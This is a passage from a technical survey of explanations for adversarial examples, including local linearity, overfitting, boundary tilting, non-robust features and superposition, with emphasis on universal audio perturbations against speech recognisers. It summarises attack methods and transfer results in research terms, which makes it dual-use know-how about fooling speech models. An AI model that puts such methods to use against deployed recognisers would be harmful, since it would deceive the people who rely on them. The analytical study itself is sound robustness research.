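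Shared sensitive directions may come partly from the architecture. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position. If the layer is linear and its edges wrap around, a regular wave pattern added to any image comes out as a wave of the same frequency, only stronger or weaker. Tsuzuku and Sato (2018) proved in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* that in a stack of these layers, with no nonlinearity or downsampling, a single wave pattern can be the most damaging perturbation.

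The prediction held up fairly well in real networks, even though they are not linear. Tsuzuku and Sato added one fixed wave to ImageNet photographs and tested it on four networks. With a limit of 10 brightness levels, the wave changed 35% to 50% of the labels, compared with 8% to 12% for random noise. With a limit of 20, it changed 62% to 76%, compared with 15% to 20% for random noise. In most cases, networks without convolution were not especially sensitive to any particular frequency. This is good evidence that the design of image networks creates some of the agreement that local linearity alone does not.

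### A single step on a speech recogniser

Carlini and Wagner found that the fast gradient sign method could not make DeepSpeech output a chosen phrase. To see why, they measured the loss of the target phrase along two straight lines from the original recording, one in the direction of the method's single step and the other towards an adversarial example that their iterative attack had already found. Close to the recording, the loss fell faster along the single-step line, as the linear approximation predicts, but it soon levelled off. DeepSpeech outputs the phrase only when the loss is below about 10, and the loss got that low only along the line towards the known adversarial example.

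The single-step attack worked as an untargeted attack, although iterative methods needed less distortion for the same result. Carlini and Wagner give no success rates for either version. They describe their evidence that linearity fails in audio as preliminary.

Their explanation is that the MFCC calculation and the many steps of DeepSpeech's recurrent layers make the output strongly nonlinear. These layers are long short-term memory (LSTM) networks, which Goodfellow and colleagues had listed among the designs made to behave very linearly so that they are easier to train. Both claims could be right, because a single LSTM step may be close to linear, but DeepSpeech takes 50 steps per second of audio, each depending on the one before, so small deviations can compound.

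Local linearity may still matter for speech even though the targeted attack failed. A target phrase requires many symbols to change in the right places, and a gradient calculated at the original recording poorly predicts how those changes interact. An untargeted attack is much easier because any errors in the transcript will do. Iterative attacks also depend on the linear approximation, but they recalculate it after every small step. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) describes the iterative attack as stronger and slower than the single-step version. It also notes that a targeted attack that fails to produce its phrase may still badly damage the transcript.

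The spectrogram step creates a further problem for universal perturbations. Suppose that speech has amplitude a in some frequency band, that the perturbation has amplitude b in the same band, and that their phases differ by an angle θ. The energy in the band is then

a² + 2ab·cos θ + b²

The linear approximation keeps the middle term and drops b². With a = 10 and b = 1, the perturbation changes the energy from 100 to 121 if the two waves are in phase and to 81 if they are in opposite phase. A per-example attacker can choose the phase to suit the recording, but a universal attacker cannot, because at 1,000 Hz a recording that starts half a millisecond later has the opposite phase.

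Over many recordings, the middle term averages to zero and only b² remains, which raises the average energy from 100 to 101. The fixed sound still disturbs each recording, but in an unpredictable direction, as noise does. In a band where the speech has no energy, the sound raises the energy from 0 to 1 whatever its phase, which is a large change on the logarithmic scale that MFCCs use.

If this reasoning is right, the gradients of different utterances agree very little when compared sample by sample, and a universal perturbation added to speech works mainly through effects that the linear approximation ignores. The argument covers only the first stage of the recogniser. Directly comparing the gradients of many utterances would test it.

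### Are less linear models more robust?

*Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2020) collects two objections to the linear account: some adversarial examples violate local linearity, and less linear classifiers are not more robust.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the linearity assumption on image networks. Many such networks are piecewise linear, which means that the input space divides into regions and the network is exactly linear inside each one. They computed every region on the straight line from an image to its single-step adversarial version. The line crossed many regions, so the assumption does not hold strictly. In one set of normally trained networks, it typically crossed 1.36 times as many regions as a line of equal length in a random direction.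 The gradient along the line differed from the gradient at the image by more than 250% on average.

This rules out the strict version of the account, but the attack only requires the loss to keep rising in the direction in which it moves the input, and that can happen even while most components of the gradient change. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) describes a milder departure from linearity, in which networks are nearly linear around test images but small deviations from one step to the next add up in adversarial directions. Those directions are therefore less linear than random ones, as Sotoudeh and Thakur also found.

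Zhang and colleagues support the objection about robustness by citing *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (Tabacof and Valle, 2015). Tabacof and Valle compared a linear classifier with a convolutional network on MNIST and judged that the linear one seemed more robust. Their results are weak evidence for this. When they added light random noise to adversarial images, the linear classifier recovered the correct label more often, but with heavy noise more of its images stayed adversarial. The perturbations that fooled it were also smaller on average, with a standard deviation of 18 grey levels, compared with 23 for the convolutional network.

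Tanay and Griffin (2016) make a stronger case in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. They enlarged MNIST digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which multiplies the number of inputs by about 50. To fool a linear classifier on 99% of the digits, the perturbation still had to be just as visible. The shift εmn grows with n, but the digit's own score grows at the same rate.

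The objection is correct for enlarged images, where the extra pixels are copies or blends of the old ones and the weights match the digit as well as before. It fails when most of the input is unrelated to the weights, because the input's own contribution then grows only with √n. Recording the same speech at twice the sampling rate should therefore not by itself make a recogniser easier to fool. A large number of dimensions makes a model vulnerable only if the model spreads its weights over directions that carry little useful signal.

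Tanay and Griffin also constructed a problem in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples, so linearity is not sufficient to produce them. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learns to ignore the left half. Changing an image along the classifier's weight vector turns a black right half grey and then white, which produces a genuine image of the other class.

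Some less linear models do resist attack. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) describes a task on which every error-free linear classifier is easy to fool, while a quadratic classifier is more robust because it can detect the orientation of a line. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a radial basis function network, which responds strongly only near stored patterns. Under the single-step attack it got 55.4% of MNIST digits wrong, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits.

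Networks trained to resist attacks are often more linear, which is the strongest evidence against calling vulnerable networks "too linear". Sotoudeh and Thakur found up to five times fewer linear regions in such networks along the same lines through input space. The formula for the shift suggests an explanation. A small step changes the loss by ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values, so a perfectly linear function can be safe if its slope is gentle. The weakness comes from a steep total slope, which local linearity makes easy to exploit.

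### Per-example and universal attacks compared

For per-example attacks, the linear account explains why a quiet sound can do harm when random noise of the same loudness does almost none, and why there are many such sounds. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) uses the linear approximation to estimate how many mutually perpendicular perturbations fool a model on one input. If the best perturbation of a given ℓ2 size raises the loss ten times as much as necessary, up to 100 perpendicular perturbations of that size each raise it enough. A search on one recording needs to find only one of them. This is consistent with the result of Lu and colleagues, who found that a sound made for one utterance almost never silenced other utterances. The linear account explains much less about how an attacker can make a model transcribe a whole chosen phrase.

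Local linearity explains how weak agreement between inputs can add up to a strong universal effect, and why a universal perturbation should have to be louder than one tailored to a single input. If the universal perturbation has 10% of the tailored one's effect at the same amplitude, it needs ten times the amplitude, or 20 dB more, to shift the score equally far. Local linearity does not determine that percentage, so it does not predict how much louder the universal perturbation must be.

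## Overfitting and too little training data

A model overfits when it learns chance patterns in its training data as well as patterns that hold for new data. Work on adversarial examples applies the term to both recognisers and perturbations. A recogniser can overfit its training recordings, which might leave errors for an attacker to find. A perturbation can overfit the utterance it was made for, so that it works on that utterance but fails on others. Of these two kinds of overfitting, only the recogniser's could explain why adversarial perturbations exist.

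### Rare pockets of error

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They suggested that a network's errors might lie in "pockets" of such low probability that test images almost never land in one, even though every image has one nearby. They compared the pockets to the rational numbers, which take up no length on the number line but lie arbitrarily close to every point on it.

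Tanay and Griffin turned the analogy into a classifier that labels numbers as positive or negative. It labels every irrational number correctly and every rational number incorrectly. A number picked at random is irrational with probability 1, so the classifier looks perfect in testing. But an attacker can fool it on any number by changing that number very slightly to a rational one.

With the same classifier, per-example attacks succeed on every input, but universal attacks succeed on practically none. A fixed step v turns an irrational x into a rational number only if x = q − v for some rational q, and numbers of that form also take up no length. The step therefore causes almost no errors, except on numbers so close to zero that it changes their sign. Pockets could support a universal perturbation only if they lay in the same direction from most inputs, and then they would no longer be random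 faults. Since one quiet sound defeats DeepSpeech on nearly 90% of new recordings, random pockets cannot be the whole explanation for speech.

Another objection, from Goodfellow and colleagues, is that separate networks often misclassify the same adversarial example and give it the same wrong label. Random faults in models with excess capacity should not produce this agreement. On MNIST, a maxout network and a linear softmax classifier chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time when both were wrong. Goodfellow and colleagues also averaged the outputs of twelve networks, which should cancel out faults specific to any one network. Perturbations computed against a single member still gave the ensemble an error rate of 87.9%. However, all twelve networks had trained on the same digits, so averaging could not remove faults that came from the data.

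Szegedy and colleagues studied this problem by splitting the MNIST training digits into two halves. They trained two networks of different sizes on one half and a third network on the other. They then made adversarial examples for each network and enlarged the perturbations to a common size.

| Networks compared | Errors on the other network's adversarial examples |
|---|---|
| Same half of the data, different design | 96% and 98% |
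| Different halves, same design | 27% and 43% |
| Different halves, different design | 22% and 50% |
| Random noise of the same size | under 3% |

Adversarial examples made for a network trained on one half of the data fool a network trained on the other half far more often than noise does. If the errors were all accidents of the training sample, the examples should do no better than noise, so Goodfellow and colleagues are right that random overfitting is not enough to explain the errors. But the sample clearly matters too, because two networks' errors were much more alike when they shared training data than when they shared a design.

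### A boundary that tilts

Tanay and Griffin also attribute adversarial examples to overfitting, but they describe a systematic fault rather than random pockets of misclassified inputs. Natural inputs vary much more in some directions than in others, and a classifier can rely heavily on a direction in which they barely vary without losing much accuracy.

Suppose each input has a coordinate x, which is +1 in one class and −1 in the other, and a coordinate z that carries no information and has a standard deviation of 0.001. A sensible classifier looks only at the sign of x. A tilted one uses the sign of

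s = x + 100z

On natural inputs, the term 100z is usually about 0.1 in size, so the tilted classifier makes almost no mistakes. An attacker who lowers z by 0.015 lowers the score by 1.5, which is enough to make the classifier misclassify every input in the positive class. The attacker would have to change x by more than 1 to fool the sensible classifier.

Tanay and Griffin work out the cost of tilting for Gaussian data. If the boundary swings from angle θ₁ to θ₂ towards the low-variance direction, and r is the ratio of the small standard deviation to the large one, the share of inputs that change label is

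(1/π) · [arctan(r·tan θ₂) − arctan(r·tan θ₁)]

With r = 0.001, swinging from 10% to 90% of a right angle changes only 0.2% of the labels.

In the example, the same change of −0.015 works on every positive input, so a boundary with the same tilt everywhere allows both per-example and universal attacks. (With any linear classifier, a fixed change that fools it on one class cannot also fool it on the other.) A deep network's boundary could instead tilt in a different direction around each input, which would allow only per-example attacks. The tilting account does not determine which of these happens.

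Tanay and Griffin showed that fitting noise can cause the tilt. They took their earlier images, which had a noisy left half and a black or white right half, and replaced 5% of them with pure noise with unpredictable labels. A linear classifier with suitable regularisation, which limits how closely it fits the training data, stayed within about 3 degrees of the ideal direction. Without regularisation, the classifier fitted even the noise images and tilted by about 87 degrees, and barely visible perturbations then fooled it.

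A classifier's boundary can tilt even without overfitting in the usual sense. When Tanay and Griffin rescaled every MNIST pixel to a common range of variation before training and chose the regularisation that gave the best accuracy, the classifier became slightly more accurate, but its boundary was still tilted by 95% of a right angle. Rescaling had magnified pixels that hardly vary. A speech front end that gives quiet frequency bands the same variance as loud ones could have a similar effect.

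All these experiments used linear classifiers, and Tanay and Griffin hypothesize that their explanation extends to deep networks. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) builds on this hypothesis and conjectures that adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked inputs, works by removing the tilt.

### How much data robustness needs

Even a learning method that makes the best possible use of its data can produce a vulnerable model if it has too little. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved this for a simple problem with two equally likely classes, y = +1 and y = −1. An input has d coordinates and is

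x = y·θ* + Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate

The unknown pattern θ* has length √d, so a typical coordinate of it has size 1. The noise can be much larger, up to a constant times d^(1/4). For one second of audio, d is 16,000 and d^(1/4) is about 11. Writing c for constants that do not depend on d (and may differ from line to line), they proved three bounds:

- One labelled example is enough for accuracy. A linear classifier with weights w = y·x has an error rate of at most 1%, with high probability.
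- If an attacker may change each coordinate by up to ε, the average of n examples gives weights with an error rate of at most 1% under attack, provided that n ≥ c·ε²√d. This holds for ε between ¼·d^(−1/4) and ¼, and for smaller ε one example is enough.
- At the highest noise level, if n ≤ c·ε²√d / log d, every learning method has an expected error rate under attack of at least ½(1 − 1/d), which is practically guessing.

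For a fixed ε, robustness therefore requires more data than accuracy, by a factor that grows roughly as √d. For one second of audio, √d is about 126, but the constants are unknown, so this figure doesn't predict how much more data a real recogniser would need.

The gap arises because noise in a classifier's weights mostly cancels on natural inputs, but an attacker can make all of it add up. Suppose d = 16,000, σ = 5 and ε = 0.5, and every coordinate of θ* is +1 or −1. (This ε is above the range of the second bound, but it keeps the numbers simple.) A classifier built from one example has weights equal to θ* plus noise. A clean input from the positive class gets an average score of 16,000, with a standard deviation of about 3,300, so errors are very rare. The weights have an average absolute value of about 4.1, nearly all of it noise. An attacker who moves every coordinate by 0.5 against its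 weight lowers the score by 0.5 × 4.1 × 16,000, or about 33,000, and succeeds. Averaging 100 examples cuts the noise in each weight from 5 to 0.5 and the average absolute value of the weights to about 1. The same attack then lowers the score by only about 8,000 and fails.

The proof of the third bound is the best reply to Goodfellow and colleagues. A learner can form a best estimate of θ* from n examples. The attacker subtracts this estimate from every input in the positive class and adds it to every input in the negative class. When n is small, the estimate is within ε, and the attack makes the two classes indistinguishable to any learner that has seen only those examples. The same perturbation works on new inputs and against every learning method, so different models can make the same errors because they all lack the same information.

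This reply works less well for models trained on different data. In the calculation above, estimates from two separate sets of 25 examples would correlate at about 0.5, and estimates from two single examples at about 0.04. This is at least consistent with the experiment on the two halves of MNIST, where the shared errors became less common but did not disappear. The proof also uses one pattern with opposite signs for the two classes, so it does not quite show that a single fixed sound would work on all speech.

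The gap between accuracy and robustness also depends on the data. In a second model, where every coordinate is +1 or −1, a classifier can round each coordinate to the nearer value. This removes any perturbation smaller than 1, and one training example is again enough. MNIST digits are close to this case because they are nearly black and white. Rounding is unlikely to help a speech recogniser, because waveforms are not close to two-valued.

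Schmidt and colleagues also found the gap in real images. They adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The network overfit: under attack, it correctly classified nearly all the training images but only 47% of the test images, compared with about 87% of the test images without an attack. Ordinary networks are vulnerable in a different way, because small perturbations can make them fail even on their training images. Szegedy and colleagues reduced accuracy on those images to 0%.

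The effect of network size is also hard to explain by simple overfitting. Larger networks can memorise more, so overfitting should make them easier to fool, but *Dense Hopfield Networks in the Teacher-Student Setting* (2024) describes the opposite as a common observation. *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) concludes that robust training needs many parameters as well as a lot of data. In speech, OpenAI trained the original Whisper models on 680,000 hours of audio, and very faint per-example perturbations still fool them. This is compatible with the theory of Schmidt and colleagues, which doesn't specify how much speech would be enough, but that omission also makes the theory hard to refute.

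### Retraining on universal perturbations

If a network fails on universal perturbations because its training data contained none, adding some should help. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested this on the image classifier VGG-F by computing ten universal perturbations and training the network for five more passes through the training images. Each image had a 50% chance of receiving one of the ten, scaled to the smallest size that fooled the network on that image.

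A new universal perturbation computed for the retrained network changed the label of 76.2% of validation images, compared with 93.7% before retraining. A second round of retraining with ten new perturbations gave 80.0%, and further rounds did not bring the rate below 76.2%.

The network evidently had many more weaknesses than ten perturbations could reveal. Universal perturbations for one network can point in very different directions. Five that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed for GoogLeNet were nearly perpendicular, with normalised inner products of at most 0.1, where 1 would mean the same direction. A network that learns to resist perturbations in ten directions can therefore easily remain vulnerable in others.

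The result gives little evidence about whether the network had too little data in the sense of Schmidt and colleagues. Their bounds are on the number of independent examples, and retraining added altered copies of old photographs but no new ones. A direct test on speech would be to train the same recogniser on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 hours of recordings and compute a new universal perturbation for each version. If lack of data is the cause, fooling the versions trained on more hours should require a louder perturbation.

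The result also doesn't rule out that training can help. A network can easily learn to resist ten perturbations fixed in advance, whereas adversarial training keeps computing new ones as the network changes. Mummadi and colleagues found that adversarial training protects image classifiers better against universal perturbations than against per-example ones. This makes sense because the universal attacker has fewer options.

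### When the perturbation overfits

A perturbation computed on one recording can exploit anything about that recording, including the speaker's voice and the exact timing of each sound. In *Time Shuffle*, Deng, Ye and colleagues argue that existing audio attacks overfit both the source recording and the model used to compute them.

Deng and colleagues first tested how much recognisers depend on the order of sound in time. They cut each phoneme (a single speech sound) into three pieces and shuffled the pieces, keeping the phonemes in order. The word error rate rose from 2% to 20% for wav2vec 2.0, from 2% to 24% for a Conformer model and from 2.9% to 47% for CRDNN. They report that people cannot understand the shuffled speech, yet two of the models still got more than three quarters of the words right. They conclude that speech models rely mainly on very short local features. For recognisers,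 the experiment supports this only within a phoneme, because they did not shuffle longer segments in the recognition task. Errors also rose at least tenfold, so order within a phoneme matters quite a lot.

Their attack uses the same shuffling. At each step, it adds the gradient for the original recording to the gradients for three shuffled copies, so that the perturbation cannot depend too much on one exact arrangement. They computed untargeted perturbations on wav2vec 2.0 for 300 LibriSpeech recordings and tested the perturbed recordings on the other two models. Compared with a basic iterative attack, shuffling raised the word error rate from 12.4% to 24.5% on the Conformer and from 15.8% to 26.3% on CRDNN.

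This is good evidence that shuffling helps a perturbation work on other models, but weak evidence that the basic attack had overfitted the recording, because each perturbation was tested only on its own carrier. Shuffling also made the attack stronger on wav2vec 2.0 itself, raising the word error rate from 144% to 170%. Part of the gain may come from a more thorough search, since both attacks took 30 steps but the shuffling attack computed four gradients per step and the basic attack computed one. The transplant test by Lu and colleagues, in which sounds computed for one utterance almost never silenced others, is more direct evidence of overfitting to the carrier. Repeating it with perturbations from the shuffling attack would show whether shuffling reduces that overfitting.

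A universal attack reduces it by averaging over real recordings. Suppose that each utterance's gradient is the sum of a part common to all utterances and a part peculiar to that one, and that the peculiar parts are independent. If the common part has a share a of the gradient's energy, its share in the average over K utterances is

a / (a + (1 − a)/K)

With a = 1%, the common part makes up 1% of the energy for one utterance, about 50% for 100 and 98% for 5,000. A search on one recording therefore depends mostly on details specific to that recording, while a search on thousands depends mostly on what they share, if they share anything. Shuffled copies of one recording work less well than different recordings because they all keep the same speaker and words.

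This would explain why the perturbation that Neekhara and colleagues computed on 5,000 recordings worked almost as well on new ones. Images show a similar pattern. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues needed only 500 photographs, fewer than one for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, to compute a perturbation that fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new photographs. With 10,000 photographs, the perturbation fooled it on 80.8% of those photographs and 78.9% of new ones.

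## Non-robust features: fragile patterns that help the model

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that a model vulnerable to adversarial perturbations may have learned exactly what it should. Datasets contain faint patterns that predict the label in both the training data and new data, so a model becomes more accurate by using them. An attacker can reverse these patterns with a change too small for people to notice. The explanations so far instead trace the perturbations to a weakness in the model, either in the shape of its function or in what it learned from too little data.

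### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues give their definitions for two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. It is useful if it correlates with the label:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if the correlation stays positive even when an attacker chooses the worst permitted perturbation δ for each input:

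E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second.

Suppose that each input has two coordinates. The first equals the label y plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The second equals 0.001y plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001. Both have a correlation of 0.71 with the label, so they are equally useful. If an attacker moves each coordinate by up to 0.002 against the label, the first coordinate's correlation hardly changes, but the second's goes from +0.71 to −0.71.

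Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a model will use both coordinates. Ignoring the fragile one would make it less accurate. In Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary, by contrast, the fragile coordinate carried no information, and a better classifier would have ignored it. In speech, a fragile but useful feature could be a faint high-frequency component that tends to accompany certain consonants.

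Ilyas and colleagues found that a network's robustness depends heavily on which features its training data contain. They used an adversarially trained network to rebuild the CIFAR-10 photographs so that only the features this network relied on still predicted the label. Ordinary training on the rebuilt images produced a network with good accuracy and moderate resistance to attack. When they rebuilt the images with a normally trained network instead, ordinary training produced an accurate network with almost no resistance.

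### The relabelling experiment

Their best-known experiment tests whether the perturbations contain useful features. For each training image, they picked a class at random and computed a small per-example perturbation that made a normally trained network output that class. They then labeled the perturbed image with that class. A photograph of a dog that the network classified as a cat was therefore labeled "cat", although people would still see a dog. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on clean photographs with their correct labels.

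In this training set, the perturbation is almost the only thing that connects an image to its label. If the perturbations only exploited quirks of the first network, the new network would learn those quirks and do no better than guessing on clean photographs.

| Training set | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on clean Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
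| Each image perturbed towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Each image perturbed towards a class fixed by its original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row shows a harder version of the test. For example, every dog image is labeled "cat", so the visible features of a dog reliably predict the wrong label. A network that learned from those features would call every clean dog image a cat. The new network still classified about 44% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

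The harder version is also better evidence, because a perturbation towards a random class can contain traces of robust features. For example, a feature might be +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with an attacker able to shift it by only 0.1. If the labels are random, the feature doesn't correlate with them before the attack, but shifting it towards "cat" or "dog" to match the label creates a slight correlation that a network can learn from. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this effect with ten simple features that are provably robust. A linear classifier using only these features reached 23.5% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images when trained on the random-class set, but only 6.8% when trained on the fixed-class set. Some of the 63.3% accuracy from the random-class set may therefore come from robust features, but Goh found no such leakage behind the 43.7% from the fixed-class set.

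Not every per-example perturbation contains useful features. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) computed perturbations that pushed one network towards the target class while ten other networks kept the correct label. These perturbations fooled the first network about 99% of the time and almost never fooled a newly trained one. Nakkiran then repeated the harder relabelling test, moving every image to the next class in the list. With ordinary perturbations, the new network got 24% to 33% of clean photographs right, depending on the type of size limit. With the perturbations designed to fool only one network, it got less than 3% right, because it had learned the visible features and their wrong labels.

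Ilyas and colleagues replied that they never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. Nakkiran also calls their definition vacuous, because for every robust feature you can construct a non-robust one that agrees with it on all natural data. If so, every dataset has non-robust features by definition, and the case for the theory depends on the experiments.

### The same experiment with universal perturbations

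Universal perturbations should be a purer case of non-robust features than per-example ones, because a useful feature is a pattern across the dataset rather than a property of any single image. In the two-coordinate example, lowering the second coordinate by 0.002 works against every input in the positive class. A search that averages over many inputs should therefore favour such features.

Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, found the opposite. Like Ilyas and colleagues, they perturbed images towards random classes, relabelled them as those classes and trained new networks on them. They used ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes, such as dog, bird and truck, and made both kinds of perturbation by projected gradient descent with the same size limit. The best network trained on per-example perturbations classified 74.5% of clean test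 photographs correctly. The best one trained on universal perturbations classified 23.2% correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

Universal perturbations fail on some images, so Park and colleagues kept only the images on which they succeeded and shrank the per-example training set to match. The gap was just as clear under a limit on the change to each pixel (78.7% versus 26.5%) and on CIFAR-10 (64.3% versus 23.3%).

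They also varied the number of images that shared a perturbation:

| Images sharing one perturbation | Accuracy on clean photographs | Percentage points above guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.5% | 64.5 |
| 2 | 57.1% | 47.1 |
| 4 | 61.3% | 51.3 |
| 8 | 57.4% | 47.4 |
| 16 | 34.3% | 24.3 |
| 32 | 21.8% | 11.8 |
| 256 | 19.1% | 9.1 |

Most of the loss occurs by 32 images, long before the perturbation is universal in practice. The small rise at four images probably means little. The 23.2% may be higher than the 19.1% for 256 images because it is the best result from a search over several sets of training settings, whereas Park and colleagues used one fixed set for this series.

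The loss is not caused by images having to share a perturbation's size limit. If two images split the limit evenly, each would get half, so Park and colleagues computed per-example perturbations under half the limit. The new network reached 76.6% with these, compared with 57.1% when two images shared a perturbation at the full limit. The variety of the images also matters little, since perturbations computed on images from a single class gave 23.9%, and those from a single subclass, such as terriers, gave 27.1%.

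With scores this low, leakage of robust features is a serious concern. Park and colleagues checked for it under the per-pixel limit, where the ordinary result was 26.5%. When they gave every image the label of the next class in the list, so that robust features predicted the wrong label, the new network still reached 19.1%. They also took the internal features of previously trained networks and fitted only a final linear layer to the relabelled images. Features from normally trained networks gave between 26.4% and 36.9%, while features from an adversarially trained network gave 22.3%.

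So leakage could explain much of the 26.5%, but not why the new network did better than chance when the robust features were misleading. Universal perturbations do contain non-robust features, but apparently far fewer than per-example perturbations.

### Why a shared perturbation need not contain shared features

A perturbation can be completely universal without containing any useful feature. The attacker computes it on one network, so averaging over many images removes what is specific to each image but not what is specific to the network. For example, a fixed change that exploits Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary works on a whole class, but a relabelling experiment would reveal nothing useful in it.

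Per-example perturbations can also use different fragile features for different photographs. One photograph may need only a little more feather-like texture for the network to output "bird", and another may need a beak-like edge. Thousands of such perturbations could together cover most of the fragile features that the network associates with birds, while a universal perturbation needs only the few that work on nearly any photograph. Park and colleagues make the related suggestion that a shared perturbation has to interact with different non-robust features in different images.

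Their experiment may underestimate what a universal perturbation contains. The training set has 10,000 images, and each perturbation is shared among 256 of them, so there are only about 40 distinct perturbations. A new network can memorise these, which doesn't help it classify clean photographs. Park and colleagues report that using more universal perturbations helped only marginally. But they also found that universal perturbations for the same class look much alike, so adding more may not have added much variety.

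The leakage check supports this worry. A linear layer on the features of another normally trained network reached 35.0%, well above the 26.5% for a network trained from scratch on the same images. The perturbations evidently contained useful information that the new network failed to learn. But 35% is far below the 79% for per-example perturbations, so variety in the training set probably does not explain the whole gap.

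All of these results come from targeted gradient attacks on images. Park and colleagues did not test untargeted universal perturbations, but they expect them to behave similarly because they usually push most images towards one class anyway.

### Features in speech recognisers

Nobody seems to have published the relabelling experiment for speech recognition. *Watch What You Pretrain For* (Olivier, Abdullah and Raj, 2022) comes closest to applying the theory to speech. The paper covers recognisers with self-supervised pretraining, in which a model first learns from unlabelled recordings, typically by predicting hidden parts of the audio from the rest. Per-example perturbations that made one such recogniser output a whole sentence chosen by the attacker often worked on others, but rarely on recognisers without this pretraining.

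Olivier and colleagues hypothesise that the difference depends on how much the features learned by two models overlap. Speech is redundant, and people can follow it even when a filter has removed most of the frequencies. A recogniser therefore needs only some of the available features, and two recognisers trained from scratch may learn different ones. Pretrained models should share more features, because predicting the audio itself requires as many as possible. Imposing a whole sentence should need a large overlap, because it depends on many features at once. They say the hypothesis would be difficult to verify.

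In Nakkiran's image experiments, perturbations that failed on other networks contained no useful features. This suggests that many targeted perturbations of recognisers trained from scratch exploit peculiarities of one model rather than useful features. If Olivier and colleagues are right, these perturbations could contain useful features that other recognisers do not use. A relabelling experiment could distinguish these possibilities, because a recogniser trained on the relabelled data would have little to learn from except the perturbations.

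Whole sentences would make poor labels for such an experiment. Carlini and Wagner suspect that their attack works partly by keeping the sounds that fit the target phrase. If so, the perturbed recording would contain audible, robust evidence for its new label. Using ten spoken commands as labels would avoid much of this problem, especially if every "yes" became "no", every "no" became "stop" and so on. Repeating the experiment with one universal perturbation per command would show whether the gap Park and colleagues found also exists in speech.

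### Interference between overlapping features

A rival account blames the way a network stores its features, whether or not the features themselves are fragile. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. If h is the activity of a hidden layer, aᵢ the strength of feature i and vᵢ its direction (a vector of length 1), then the network's reading of feature j is

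vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ over i ≠ j of aᵢ(vⱼ · vᵢ)

The sum is interference from the other features. It stays small on natural inputs because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many of them slightly. If 50 features each overlap with feature j by 0.2 and the attacker raises each by 0.1, the reading of feature j rises by 50 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1, as if feature j were fully active. This is the same arithmetic as in local linearity, applied to features in a hidden layer.

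*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that small networks became easier to attack as they packed in more features per dimension, but drew no firm conclusions about networks in practice. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. In toy networks that squeeze 100 features through 20 units, they found that more superposition generally made the network more vulnerable, and that adversarial training reduced superposition.

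Their evidence from a real image network, ResNet18, is less direct, because they could not control its superposition. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a layer's activity into separate features. An iterative attack raised the average number of active features in a late layer from 126 to 351, as the interference account predicts, but a single-step attack raised it only to 128.

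In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues give the clearest demonstration that interference can cause adversarial examples. They trained small linear networks to identify the class with the most evidence. When a network had as many hidden dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. With fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded, and the perturbations pointed almost exactly in the directions predicted from the overlaps.

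In image transformers with ten classes and only two dimensions in the last hidden layer, the overlaps strongly predicted how an attack would affect classes other than the original and the target, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

Robustness does not always require less superposition. In later work, *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira et al., 2025) found that adversarial training sometimes increased the number of features a network represented while also making it more robust. This happened on simple tasks where the network had capacity to spare. On harder tasks or in smaller networks, the number of features fell.

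*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects the two accounts with a toy network whose data had 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features, which left it with less to store. The fall in superposition may therefore be only a side effect of dropping fragile features. However, the strong features were 30 times larger, so it is not surprising that the network dropped the weak ones.

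The relabelling experiment is inconclusive. Gorton and Lewis interpret the perturbations of Ilyas and colleagues as interfering combinations of useful features, and a new network could learn from these too. If they are right, the network would learn less from a universal perturbation, which repeats one combination many times. This fits the results of Park and colleagues, but nobody had predicted them from this interpretation.

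### What interference predicts for a shared sound

In the linear networks of Stevinson and colleagues, the best perturbation from class j to class k is proportional to

Wᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ)

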